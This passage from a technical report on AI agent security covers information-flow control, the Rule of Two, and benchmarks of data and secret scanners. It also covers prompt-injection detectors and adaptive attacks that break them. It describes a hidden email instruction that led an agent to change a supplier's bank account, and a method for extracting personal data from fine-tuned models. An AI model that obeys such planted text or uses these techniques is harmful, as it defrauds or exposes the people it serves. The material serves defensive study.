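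Denning's theory excludes covert channels, such as a program signaling through its effect on the machine's load. Goguen and Meseguer's theory excludes inferring forbidden facts from permitted ones, which is a concern with an assistant that can combine hundreds of documents.

### Why label tracking blocks useful work

Suppose Harrow Lamps labels anything in its assistant's context "outsider" if a stranger wrote it and "customer" if it came from the database. The web tool rejects anything labeled "customer", and the database rejects changes based on anything labeled "outsider". An employee may read a draft with either label.

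| Step | Label of the assistant's context | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the company's instructions | None | Allowed |
| Read an email about a broken lamp | Outsider | Allowed |
| Look up the order | Outsider, customer | Allowed |
| Send phone numbers to the attacker's server | Outsider, customer | Blocked |
| Look up the parcel on the carrier's site | Outsider, customer | Blocked |
| Record a new address that the customer gave | Outsider, customer | Blocked |
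| Draft a reply for an employee | Outsider, customer | Allowed |

The rules stop the theft, but they also block the parcel lookup, which is part of the assistant's job, and an address change that the company might want to add. The parcel number came from the database, so it has the same label as the phone numbers. The software also adds labels as the assistant reads and never removes them. Any part of the context might affect the model's next action, so the software has to give that action the label of everything the assistant has read.

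Harrow Lamps could make an exception and let carriers' sites receive parcel numbers. It would then have to check that each number belonged to the order, or an attacker could have the assistant put a phone number in the same field. CaMeL and FIDES, two systems covered in the section on laboratory tests, track labels in more detail to block fewer tasks.

The exposure-path search in the previous section applies the same idea to settings and code, before any data moves. Goguen and Meseguer had already criticized such methods for producing many potential flows that cannot occur but that someone still has to analyze. Harrow Lamps had two such flows, the theft paths through payroll exports that the assistant had no tool to reach.

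### Whether an account could ever gain a right

A list of current permissions may not show what an account could do later. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is "any way that O'Hara could access file X". O'Hara may have no access now but be able to change who has it, or change who can make that change, and so on.

An access matrix has a row for each account and a column for each resource, and each cell lists the account's rights over that resource. A fixed set of commands can change the matrix. One might let a file's owner give another account the right to read it, and others might create accounts or files. The precise question is whether any sequence of these commands could give a particular account a particular right.

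In 1976 Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that whether a set of commands can ever grant a forbidden right is undecidable in general. No algorithm can answer the question correctly for every access matrix and every set of commands. Their proof uses commands that imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes an account, and the rights in the matrix record the symbols on the tape. The commands grant the forbidden right only if the machine halts. An algorithm that always answered the question correctly could determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing had proved impossible.

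The proof works only if the commands can create accounts without limit, because the tape has no end. With a fixed number of accounts, resources and rights, the matrix has a finite number of states, and a program could in principle check them all. If Harrow Lamps has 20 accounts, 50 resources and four kinds of right, the matrix has 4,000 yes-or-no entries and 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible states, far too many to list. But if the commands can only add rights, a program can apply every permitted command in rounds until a round adds no rights. Each earlier round adds at least one right, so there are at most 4,000 of them before the last.

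Denning described the undecidability result as mainly of theoretical interest and looked for restrictions that would make security easy to decide. The label rules above are one example. Real cloud policies are also restricted. The AWS formula in the previous section combines a finite list of grants, limits and denials. Software can check whether a stranger's request could pass today by testing whether a logical formula has a solution. This works for the conditions that policies usually contain, such as matches on names or network addresses.

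The harder problem returns when agents can create other agents. Alhindi's software can check a whole team of agents before it starts, but only because nobody can add agents or permissions afterward. Another restriction would let each agent pass on only part of its own rights, a principle that Otsuka and colleagues call scope attenuation. No agent could then exceed the rights of the account that started the chain, however long the chain became. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying such a chain across several steps.

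### Base rates and false alarms

Permission questions usually have definite answers. Whether a file is sensitive or an email is malicious is a matter of judgment, and a classifier will sometimes be wrong. How many of its alerts are correct depends heavily on the base rate, the share of items that are real cases. If *p* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

```
precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))
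```

Here are two invented examples, one for stored files and one for incoming email:

| | Sensitive files | Malicious emails |
|---|---|---|
| Items scanned | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Real cases | 10,000 | 10 |
| Recall | 90% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 1% |
| Correct alerts | 9,000 | 9.5 |
| False alarms | 49,500 | About 10,000 |
| Precision | 15% | 0.1% |

The email classifier has better recall and a lower false-positive rate, yet only about one in 1,050 of its alerts is correct. At a minute per alert, an employee would need about 167 hours to check them all. Better recall would hardly help, since precision would still be 0.1% even if the classifier found all ten attacks. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

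A second check could examine only the flagged emails. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, precision would rise to about 8%, and the two checks together would find about 90% of the attacks. Precision would probably be lower in practice, because two classifiers may well wrongly flag the same legitimate emails.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the company responds to it. Restricting a harmless old file that nobody opens does little harm, so 15% precision may be acceptable for stored data. Automatically blocking 10,000 legitimate emails to stop nine or ten attacks would probably be unacceptable for a company that answers customers by email.

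The calculation also assumes that every email is clearly malicious or clearly not, but for an agent, whether an email is malicious depends on the task. *AgentWatcher* (2026), which describes a monitor for prompt injection, does not count an instruction as an injection if it leads to an action that the user's task requires. If the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, the monitor also treats instructions in that email as harmless. This avoids many false alarms, but anyone who had taken over Alice's mailbox could exploit it. A classifier that reads only the email cannot apply such rules because it has no information about the task.

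### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) avoids the need to detect malicious text. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

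An agent that needs all three should not operate without human approval or another reliable check. The rule is in effect a coarse form of information-flow control that treats a whole session as a single item. Without [A], no outsider's text can influence the agent. Without [B], there is nothing important to steal or damage, and without [C], the agent cannot send anything out or change anything. Developers don't need to track labels, but the rule may prohibit a combination that more detailed tracking would allow.

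Unlike the lethal trifecta, the rule covers harmful actions that need no outbound channel, such as deleting orders, because these change state. Removing the write permission and limiting the web tool to carriers' sites would bring the assistant close to the setup Meta suggests for an email agent, where a person approves each outgoing message. Meta acknowledges that this approval step can fail if the person approves messages without reading them.

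Meta's original diagram labeled any combination of two properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, objected that an agent with [A] and [C] can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". The reply makes the rule consistent, but someone now has to decide which systems matter, and a discovery tool that looks only for sensitive data could miss some of them. For example, Harrow Lamps's price list is public and contains no personal records, but an agent that can edit it might be tricked into setting every price to one cent.

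Another weakness of the Rule of Two is that it applies to one session at a time. An agent might save notes on a hostile email and read them back in a later session. The notes would keep their "outsider" label under Denning's rule, but with the Rule of Two a developer has to remember that the agent's own notes may be untrustworthy input.

The Rule of Two can also fail when agents work together, as Alhindi showed with an accounts team of agents at an invented company. One agent read suppliers' emails, while others checked invoices, approved payments and sent the money. A coordinator directed them and could also change suppliers' bank details. Each agent satisfied the rule on its own, but a graph search showed that text from an email could reach four agents that could both see private data and change state.

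Alhindi then sent the team an email with a genuine invoice and a hidden instruction for any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The instruction reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and in seven the coordinator changed the account. No money went to the attacker during the test, but the next payment would have gone to the new account. The attack worked by changing a stored record, so it needed no outbound channel controlled by the attacker. In a redesigned team, a simple program extracted four fields from each invoice and no model read the email. The instruction reached no agent in 40 runs. The test covered only one team, one email and one fairly old model, GPT-4o mini, so the rate of seven in 40 is weak evidence about other systems, although the graph result doesn't depend on the model.

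### What has to be measured

The recall, false-positive rate and base rate used in the base-rate formula cannot be derived from theory. Recall and the false-positive rate depend on the classifier and on the files or messages a company has. The base rate depends on how much sensitive data employees leave in the wrong places and how many attackers plant instructions. An attacker can also keep rewriting a message until it gets past the classifier, so recall on a fixed set of test emails may overstate how well the classifier works in use.

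A graph search can establish that a path exists, but not how often a model would follow it. Theory also cannot determine how many permissions an administrator can remove before the agent's work suffers. In Alhindi's AgentDojo experiment, agents with only the necessary functions completed 58% of tasks when nobody attacked them, compared with 68% for agents with every function. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop in performance.

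## Benchmarks of tools that find sensitive data and credentials

Researchers usually measure a detector's precision and recall by running it on data that people have labeled. Microsoft's open-source kit Presidio appears in most recent tests of personal-data detectors. Its scores range from 0.97 to below 0.10, where 1 is perfect. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the studies counted.

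### Personal data in tables and scanned pages

Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025), in *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, tested several systems on 2,061 columns from 66 anonymized tables in a public collection. They labeled each column by hand as sensitive or not, taking the rest of the table into account, and had each system decide whether each column was sensitive.

| System | Precision | Recall |
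|---|---|---|
| Google DLP | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Presidio | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini, detection only | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o-mini, detect-then-reflect | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 14B, detection only | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 14B, detect-then-reflect | 0.73 | 0.94 |

Google DLP and Presidio treat every column that matches a type of personal data as sensitive. Nearly half of the columns they flagged were harmless, and they missed more than a third of the sensitive ones.

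The "detect-then-reflect" method uses a language model in two steps. In the detection step, the model receives a column's name and five of its values, and chooses a type such as "address" or "phone number", or none. If it chooses a type, it moves to the reflection step, where it receives all the table's column headings, five sample rows and the types it found in other columns, and decides whether the column is sensitive in that table. At Harrow Lamps, this could distinguish customers' home addresses from suppliers' warehouse addresses.

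Reflection can only remove alerts. A column that the model missed in the detection step never reaches the reflection step, so reflection can raise precision but not recall. With reflection, Qwen3 14B, an open model that a company can run on its own machines, gained 16 points of precision and lost three of recall. When it was given the whole table without the detection step, its precision was 0.76 and its recall was 0.89. Both versions had an F1 score of 0.82. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low.

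With the full method, Qwen3 14B took 1.62 seconds per column and used 11.4 GB of graphics memory. Google DLP took 0.16 seconds per column. At those speeds, processing 100,000 columns one at a time would take about 45 hours with Qwen3 14B and about four and a half with Google DLP. The smaller Qwen3 8B took 0.46 seconds per column, with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.87. GPT-4o-mini took 1.20 seconds per column and cost about five cents per table, but a company using it would have to send samples of its data to OpenAI.

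Pattern-based tools do much better on numbers with a fixed format. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, examined a collection of 400,000 scanned pages that tobacco companies had released through litigation. A team of nine people had found sensitive personal data on 15,956 of them, including 2,342 Social Security numbers. Larson and Leach ran four tools on 1,773 labeled documents and measured the share of documents with a Social Security number in which each tool found one:

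| Tool | Document-level recall |
|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.97 |
| Google DLP | 0.93 |
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.77 |
| Microsoft Azure's language service | 0.70 |

The tools covered few other types of data. Of the eleven sensitive types that the team recorded, only Social Security numbers and age were supported by all four tools, and seven were not detected by any of them. The tools could recognize addresses and phone numbers, but could not tell a home address from an employer's. Flagging every address would have marked every letterhead in the collection, so the researchers relied on manual labeling. Language models would not necessarily have done better on Social Security numbers. Larson and Leach cite another evaluation, partly on the same collection, in which several models found them less reliably than a pattern-based method did.

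### Sensitivity that depends on context

A home address and a business address can look identical, and ordinary numbers can look like personal identifiers. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) studied 1,000 sessions that a US tutoring platform had redacted using Presidio with custom rules before sharing them. Of the 4,648 messages with redactions, 3,015 (65%) had at least one redaction that did not cover personal data. In one case, Presidio had apparently replaced the decimals in the answer to a division problem with a label for a driver's license number.

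The platform's system also missed 159 names. Students often type without capital letters, and in a simulated example Presidio recognized the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia". The researchers built a benchmark from the corrected sessions, on which a Presidio baseline had an F1 of 0.38. A language model scored 0.80 when its instructions explained that the text was about mathematics, and 0.82 when they also used information about which passages contained a lot of mathematics. Because the original messages were unavailable, a language model had judged each redaction from the surrounding conversation. The researchers reviewed a sample of its judgments and revised its instructions. Using a language model to judge the redactions may have favored language models in the comparison.

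Whether data is sensitive can depend on context outside the document. A hospital's coordinates may be harmless in one country but dangerous to publish in a conflict zone. Telkamp and Hulsebos worked with United Nations data experts on 23 humanitarian tables, nine of which contained sensitive data. Their software looked up the relevant country's data-sharing rules and gave them to the language model along with the table. GPT-4o-mini flagged all nine sensitive tables with or without the rules, but the rules reduced its false alarms from ten to four. However, the rules made Gemma 3 12B slightly less precise, and Qwen3 8B missed two sensitive tables that it had flagged without them.

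With only nine sensitive tables, these differences are uncertain. The method also works only if someone has written down what is sensitive. Harrow Lamps might consider next season's prices confidential until the catalog comes out, but no detector could identify them as confidential unless the company had specified this.

### Wider ranges of personal data

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages, containing 51 types of personal data. It grouped the types into three levels of sensitivity. The highest level included religion, health, ethnicity, political party, criminal offenses and date of birth. The middle level included government ID numbers and bank accounts, and the lowest included city and job title.

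| Detector | F1, all types | Recall, most sensitive types |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

GLiNER and the OpenAI Privacy Filter are smaller models built to label items in text. Presidio had a recall of 0.23 even on the least sensitive types, and it found only 2% of partial mentions, such as an initial with a surname or the last four digits of a number. GPT-4.1 found 78% of these partial mentions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%.

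Only 40 of the 1,000 records were in English, which probably hurt Presidio more than the language models. The text was also synthetic, and Vats and colleagues caution that generated records may state a person's religion or illness more plainly than real ones do. The levels were hard to assign. Two people who checked a sample of the labels agreed on the level 90.5% of the time, but because most items were easy to place, this was only modestly better than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

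Presidio's F1 was even lower on *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026), a benchmark that combines ten public datasets and covers 48 types of data. On a test sample of 1,398 records with 3,383 labeled items, Presidio had a precision of 0.15, a recall of 0.13 and an F1 of 0.14. This was still the best result among the eight systems tested, none of which was a large general-purpose language model.

### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

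Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, used 100,000 real chatbot conversations to set alert thresholds, because a benchmark full of personal data gives little information about how often a detector would interrupt ordinary work. For each detector and each type of data, they chose the lowest threshold that wrongly flagged no more than 0.1% of those conversations. They then measured recall at that threshold on two synthetic benchmarks, AI4Privacy and Nemotron-PII.

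One of the four detectors was the Cisco researchers' own small model, which covers 12 types of identifier. It had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons using the researchers' labels, and in 9 of 14 using the benchmarks' original labels. For payment card numbers on AI4Privacy, its recall was 0.98 by the researchers' labels, compared with 0.69 for the next best detector. It handled about 60 texts per second on a single graphics processor, while the other three handled 6 to 31. A company could use such a model to screen all its traffic and send only the flagged texts to a slower one.

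The 0.1% limit applies to each type separately, so a detector looking for all 12 types could produce up to 1,200 false alarms in 100,000 conversations. In English, the Cisco model found every card, Social Security and tax number that both sets of labels marked as real, but in Hindi and Telugu it found only about 65% of them.

### How one tool can score 0.97 and 0.14

Suppose a page in Harrow Lamps's personnel files contains six sensitive items: a name, a Social Security number, the same number again further down, a home address, a religion and an illness. A tool labels the first Social Security number correctly and mistakes its repetition for a phone number. It recognizes the name but includes the "Ms." in front of it, which the benchmark's label leaves out. It misses everything else. Its recall on this page depends on the scoring rule:

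| What the score counts | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with at least one Social Security number found | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Each Social Security number | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| All six items, with the right type and roughly the right position | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| All six items, with the right type and exact boundaries | 1 of 6 | 17% |

The published tests of Presidio differ in the same ways:

| Data | What the score counts | Result |
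|---|---|---|
| Scanned business documents | Documents with a Social Security number | Recall 0.97 |
| Table columns | Columns that are sensitive in context | F1 0.57 |
| Synthetic records in 25 languages | Mentions of 51 types, with partial overlap accepted | F1 0.20 |
| Text from ten public datasets | Mentions of 48 types, with exact boundaries | F1 0.14 |

The low score in the last row is partly due to the types of item the test includes. Of the 3,383 items in Jha's test, 873 were financial reporting tags for figures such as revenue and assets, which are not personal data in the usual sense. A tool that found everything except these tags would have a recall of 74%.

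Label mapping lowers the score further. To combine ten datasets, Jha had to map more than 80 labels to a common list, and some of the resulting categories are odd. "Person" includes eye color and height, and "credit card" includes security codes and the names of card issuers. "Name" is a separate category from "person", so a tool that correctly finds a name can lose credit for choosing the wrong label of the two.

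The gap is still huge for Social Security numbers alone. Presidio's F1 for them was 0.02 on Jha's benchmark, but there were only 16 to find, so one correct match and 82 false ones would produce that score. The scanned documents were real American business papers, while much of Jha's text is synthetic, and the labels in synthetic datasets can be questionable. For example, Hsu and Berlin found that AI4Privacy, which belongs to a series that Jha also used, labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport.

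Hsu and Berlin relabeled the data with a language model that followed written definitions, and removed many such cases. On the same output, their own detector's recall for Social Security numbers on AI4Privacy was 0.24 with the old labels and 0.92 with the new ones. The new labels may not all be right. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the disputed items in five categories, and their judgments matched the new labels about 70% of the time.

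A company choosing a tool should therefore look for a test on data like its own. A score of 0.97 is relevant to a firm searching old American personnel files for Social Security numbers, but it is weak evidence that the tool would find an illness mentioned in a customer's email.

### Passwords, keys and tokens

Secret scanners, which search for credentials, have the advantage that many keys begin with a fixed prefix. An early comparison, Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, ran nine scanners on 818 public code repositories containing 4,457 distinct secrets. Five of the results show how widely the tools differed:

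| Tool | Alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% |
| An unnamed commercial tool | 86,607 | 25% | 48% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | Under 1% | 67% |

In this test, a scanner got credit for finding a secret anywhere in the repository. The 4,457 secrets appeared in 15,084 places, because developers had copied them into several files or versions of a file. When the researchers required the exact version, file and line, the recall of GitHub's scanner fell from 36% to 3%, while Gitleaks' recall fell only from 88% to 86%. A company needs to find only one copy of a key to know that it should replace it, but must find every copy to remove the key from the code.

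The recall figures are probably too high because the benchmark leaves out any secret that didn't match at least one of the 761 search patterns used to collect candidates.

Many false alarms came from loose patterns that matched placeholders such as "testkey". Scanners also look for strings that seem random, but their measure of randomness can be wrong. TruffleHog's rated "ThisIsAReallyLongString" as slightly more random than a long jumble of letters and digits. Basak and colleagues found that scanners missed secrets partly because of outdated rules and skipped files. GitGuardian's scanner ignored web pages to avoid false alarms, although web pages were among the five file types with the most secrets.

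*IssueGuard* (2026) tested scanners on issue reports, in which developers describe bugs. TruffleHog had a precision of 55% and a recall of 94%, and Gitleaks had 49% and 90%. The study's own tool, which uses a small language model to recognize placeholders, reached 92% and 93%. TruffleHog's precision was higher than in the 2023 study, but the two studies used different data, so the tool may not have improved.

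Language models also do well at sorting candidate secrets that pattern matching has already found. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025), a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters had an F1 of 0.985 on 3,000 candidates, half of which were real secrets. Real secrets usually make up a smaller share of candidates. If only one candidate in 100 were real and the model wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless ones, about 40% of its alerts would be correct. The test also left out any secrets that the original patterns had missed.

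Scanners designed for stored code do less well on running websites. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested scanners on 194 credentials exposed in live web applications. TruffleHog, the best of the scanners that only read files, found 71 (37%). SecretSifter, a tool designed for running applications, found 151 (78%). Claude Opus helped compile the list of credentials, so it may be missing some that are hard for a language model to recognize.

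Small details in a rule can matter as much as the choice of tool. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated fake credentials from each scanner rule's own pattern and placed them in different surroundings, such as inside quotation marks or in a settings file. Mishra's own scanner detected more than 99% of them in ten kinds of surroundings, but only 52% when the credential ended in a hyphen. Some of its rules required a word boundary after the credential, and the software did not recognize one between a hyphen and a quotation mark. About one in 64 tokens of one common type would end in a hyphen. A plausible first fix made two other rules fail completely.

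Mishra found a different fault in Gitleaks, which accepted only certain characters after a credential and so could miss six of the nine types it otherwise detected. TruffleHog had no such fault but covered the fewest types. No difference in recall between the three scanners was statistically significant. The test used hundreds of credentials but only ten types, and credentials of the same type tended to be detected or missed together.

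### Checking whether a key still works

Some scanners test a suspected key by using it. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), a study of keys exposed on web pages, describes how TruffleHog does this. TruffleHog recognizes over 800 types of secret and has predefined requests for checking many of them. To check a GitHub key, for example, it requests the profile of the key's owner, and if GitHub returns the profile, the key works.

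The researchers first ran TruffleHog without these checks, then chose a smaller group of high-impact keys to verify. Before verifying them, they read each check's code to make sure it would not change or delete anything. A check logs in with someone's credential, so a badly designed one could alter data or trigger an alarm at the service.

A successful check removes almost all doubt about an alert and makes it easier to decide which keys to replace first. A failed check is harder to interpret, because the key may have expired or may work only from the company's own network. An administrator who discarded every unverified alert could therefore overlook working keys. Verification does not improve recall, because a scanner can test only the keys its patterns have found. Benchmarks made of invented keys, such as Mishra's, cannot measure the benefit of verification because none of the keys ever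 worked.

### Personal data in fine-tuned models

All these tools search text, but personal data can also end up inside a model. Companies often fine-tune existing models by training them further on their own examples. The resulting file contains numbers rather than readable records, so a scan for names or card numbers finds nothing.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, measured how much personal information an attacker could recover from a fine-tuned model. They took real medical and legal questions from Reddit, turned them into longer conversations with invented personal details, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on them. The attacker knew a person's name, could query the model, and could see the probability it assigned to each next token, but could not read its weights or training data.

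The attack begins a sentence such as "The city of residence of this person is", with the person's name in it, and searches for likely endings. Large cities are likely endings for anyone, so the attack then compares each candidate's probability with its probability after a generic sentence that names nobody:

```
score = log P(candidate | sentence about the person)
        − log P(candidate | generic sentence)
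```

A high score means that naming the person made the candidate more likely. The researchers used this correction for cities and birth dates but not for email addresses, which depend heavily on the person's name. They counted an attack as successful if the right answer was among the 50 best candidates. These are the results for the medical data:

| Detail | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
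|---|---|---|
| City | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Date of birth | 0% | 0.2% |

The first column reflects guessing, since many email addresses can be guessed from a name, so the leak is the increase after fine-tuning. The increase was larger when the attacker also knew the general subject and format of the training data. In that case, the success rate for cities rose from 7.6% before fine-tuning to 22.3% after it. In a comparison of three model sizes, larger models leaked more email addresses. The attack also worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers could fine-tune and query only through Google's interface. The success rate for email addresses on that model rose from 5.5% to 13.2%.

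An attacker with 50 candidates still has to find out which one is right. With only five candidates, the success rate for email addresses in the medical test was 4.6%. The researchers also made memorization more likely by repeating people's details across several conversations and placing them in the answers the model learned to give. A company whose records mention each customer once might see less leakage.

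Removing personal data before training is the obvious defense, and it depends on the same detectors. Furukawa and Oprea used Presidio to replace personal details with placeholders. Presidio missed nearly half of the location mentions and mistook some medication quantities for birth dates. The model trained on the cleaned data also wrote placeholders in place of personal details in 36% of the medical exchanges that called for them, such as editing a patient's email to a doctor.

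Because neither scanning the model file nor cleaning the data fully solves the problem, a company needs a record of which data it used to train each model. If Harrow Lamps fine-tuned a model on its customer emails, the record would let it restrict access to the model as strictly as access to the emails.

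## Laboratory tests of prompt-injection detection

Developers defend AI systems against planted instructions in three main ways. Some put a classifier in front of the model to flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Others train the model to ignore such text. A few redesign the system so that the model can do little harm even if it obeys the text.

To test these defenses, researchers usually give an agent an ordinary task, such as summarizing an inbox, and plant an instruction in something it will read along the way. A program then checks whether the agent carried out the instruction. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that worked. Many published rates come from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Alhindi used. Debenedetti and colleagues released it in 2024 with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking. They paired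 these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. AgentDojo also measures how many of the user's tasks the agent completes, because an agent could avoid every attack by doing nothing.

### Classifiers on fixed test sets

Most injection classifiers are small language models fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. The classifier scores each text, and the software blocks any text that scores above a threshold. A company can instead use a general-purpose language model to judge the text, or a probe, which detects signs of an injected instruction in a model's internal activations as the model processes the text.

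*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested detectors of all these types on prompts from unfamiliar sources, so the detectors could not score well just by recognizing the style of a familiar collection. The table applies its results to the earlier example in which Harrow Lamps receives a million emails, ten of them malicious. The Deepset figure covers every type of attack in the test, while the others cover only indirect injection.

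| Detector | Attacks found | Harmless text flagged | Malicious emails caught, of 10 | Legitimate emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 8% | 4.2% | About 1 | 42,000 |
| Deepset v2 | 99.8% | 82.4% | 10 | 824,000 |
| Language-model judge, least sensitive prompt | 11% | 1.4% | About 1 | 14,000 |
| Language-model judge, most sensitive prompt | 93% | 18.9% | About 9 | 189,000 |
| The researchers' own probe | 68.2% | 3.5% | About 7 | 35,000 |

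ProtectAI's classifier flagged injected text only about twice as often as harmless text. The two rows for the judge differ only in how the researchers worded its instructions. With the best wording that was practical to deploy, the judge found 46% of attacks at the same false-positive rate as the probe. The probe therefore did better, but with it Harrow Lamps would still have 35,000 wrongly flagged emails. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) evaluates detectors at low false-positive rates for this reason.

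ProtectAI's classifier scored far higher in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), where it found 78.9% of indirect injections. Both studies used version 2, so the difference from the earlier 8% comes from the test data. The researchers in the second study also fine-tuned their own classifier, which found every indirect injection. But its training data had included that type of attack, and it missed attacks of types withheld from training.

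Researchers call the tendency to flag harmless text over-defense. In the same study, a classifier flagged every prompt in two categories of harmless text, both of a kind that attackers use to carry their instructions. A detector with this fault may be reacting to a document's style rather than to any instruction in it. Common scores such as F1 can hide the problem. Because 66% of the test prompts were malicious, a rule that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 0.80.

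A flaw in the test set can also make a detector look better than it is. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports one in an early version of its own test. The malicious examples were typically about 20 words long and the harmless ones about 120, so a classifier could score almost perfectly by learning to tell short texts from long ones. Placing each injection in the middle of a longer document fixed this.

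### When the attacker adapts

On a fixed test set, the attacker gets no chance to learn from failure. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that researchers still measure most attack success rates this way, and that adaptive tests have repeatedly overturned the results. The best-known example is Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. Ten of the 12 address prompt injection:

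| Defense | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% for each |
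| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a simple secret task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

AgentDojo's own fixed attacks succeeded far less often. Their success rate was as low as 1% against the two defenses that change the prompt, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% for their defense.

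These attackers had advantages that a stranger emailing Harrow Lamps would lack. The automated attack on the classifiers received each classifier's score and verdict as feedback, and Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power because they were testing whether a defense could be broken at all, rather than how much effort it would take. They also tested the defenses on different benchmarks, so the rates can't be used to rank them. People with less information succeeded too. More than 500 participants entered an online competition, and they found 123 successful injections against the classifiers under the competition's strictest setting. On a subset of the scenarios, the participants collectively beat every defense, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers worth using, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated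 attacks.

An earlier study by Zhan, Fang and colleagues, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had a similar result. It tested eight defenses and bypassed each one more than half the time. *MUZZLE* (2026) points the same way. It used an automated attacker to find injections that worked on web agents, then ran several families of detectors over the recorded pages. All the detectors had near-perfect scores in their developers' own tests. Here, the best one found about 60% of the injections when given only the malicious text, and detection was weak on the full page. The attacker had never been run against these detectors, so the injections were not even designed to evade them. The sample is small, though, because the 817 test pages are variations of only 31 originals.

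*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li) presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which an attacking model reads each response and changes its approach. The success rate was 0–1% when only the attacker's first turn was counted, so the agents would have seemed almost immune in a test that stopped there. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also recommends adaptive tests, and advises evaluators to report results for each task as well as an overall rate.

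### How often current models obey planted text

Developers train models to resist injection by showing them many examples of planted instructions and rewarding them for continuing with the user's task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives unusually detailed results. One benchmark, from the security company Gray Swan, applied 1,804 attacks selected from the company's public competitions to 37 scenarios. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. Against Claude Opus 5, the chances were 0.4% and 4.8%. Among other companies' models, the most robust had an attack success rate of 9.2% with 15 attempts, and most had rates between 24% and 53%.

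Fable 5.1 did much worse in some of the other tests. The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. The browser attacks came from testing an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | The same, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
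| Browser use | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |
| Computer use through a graphical interface | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Coding, original Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |

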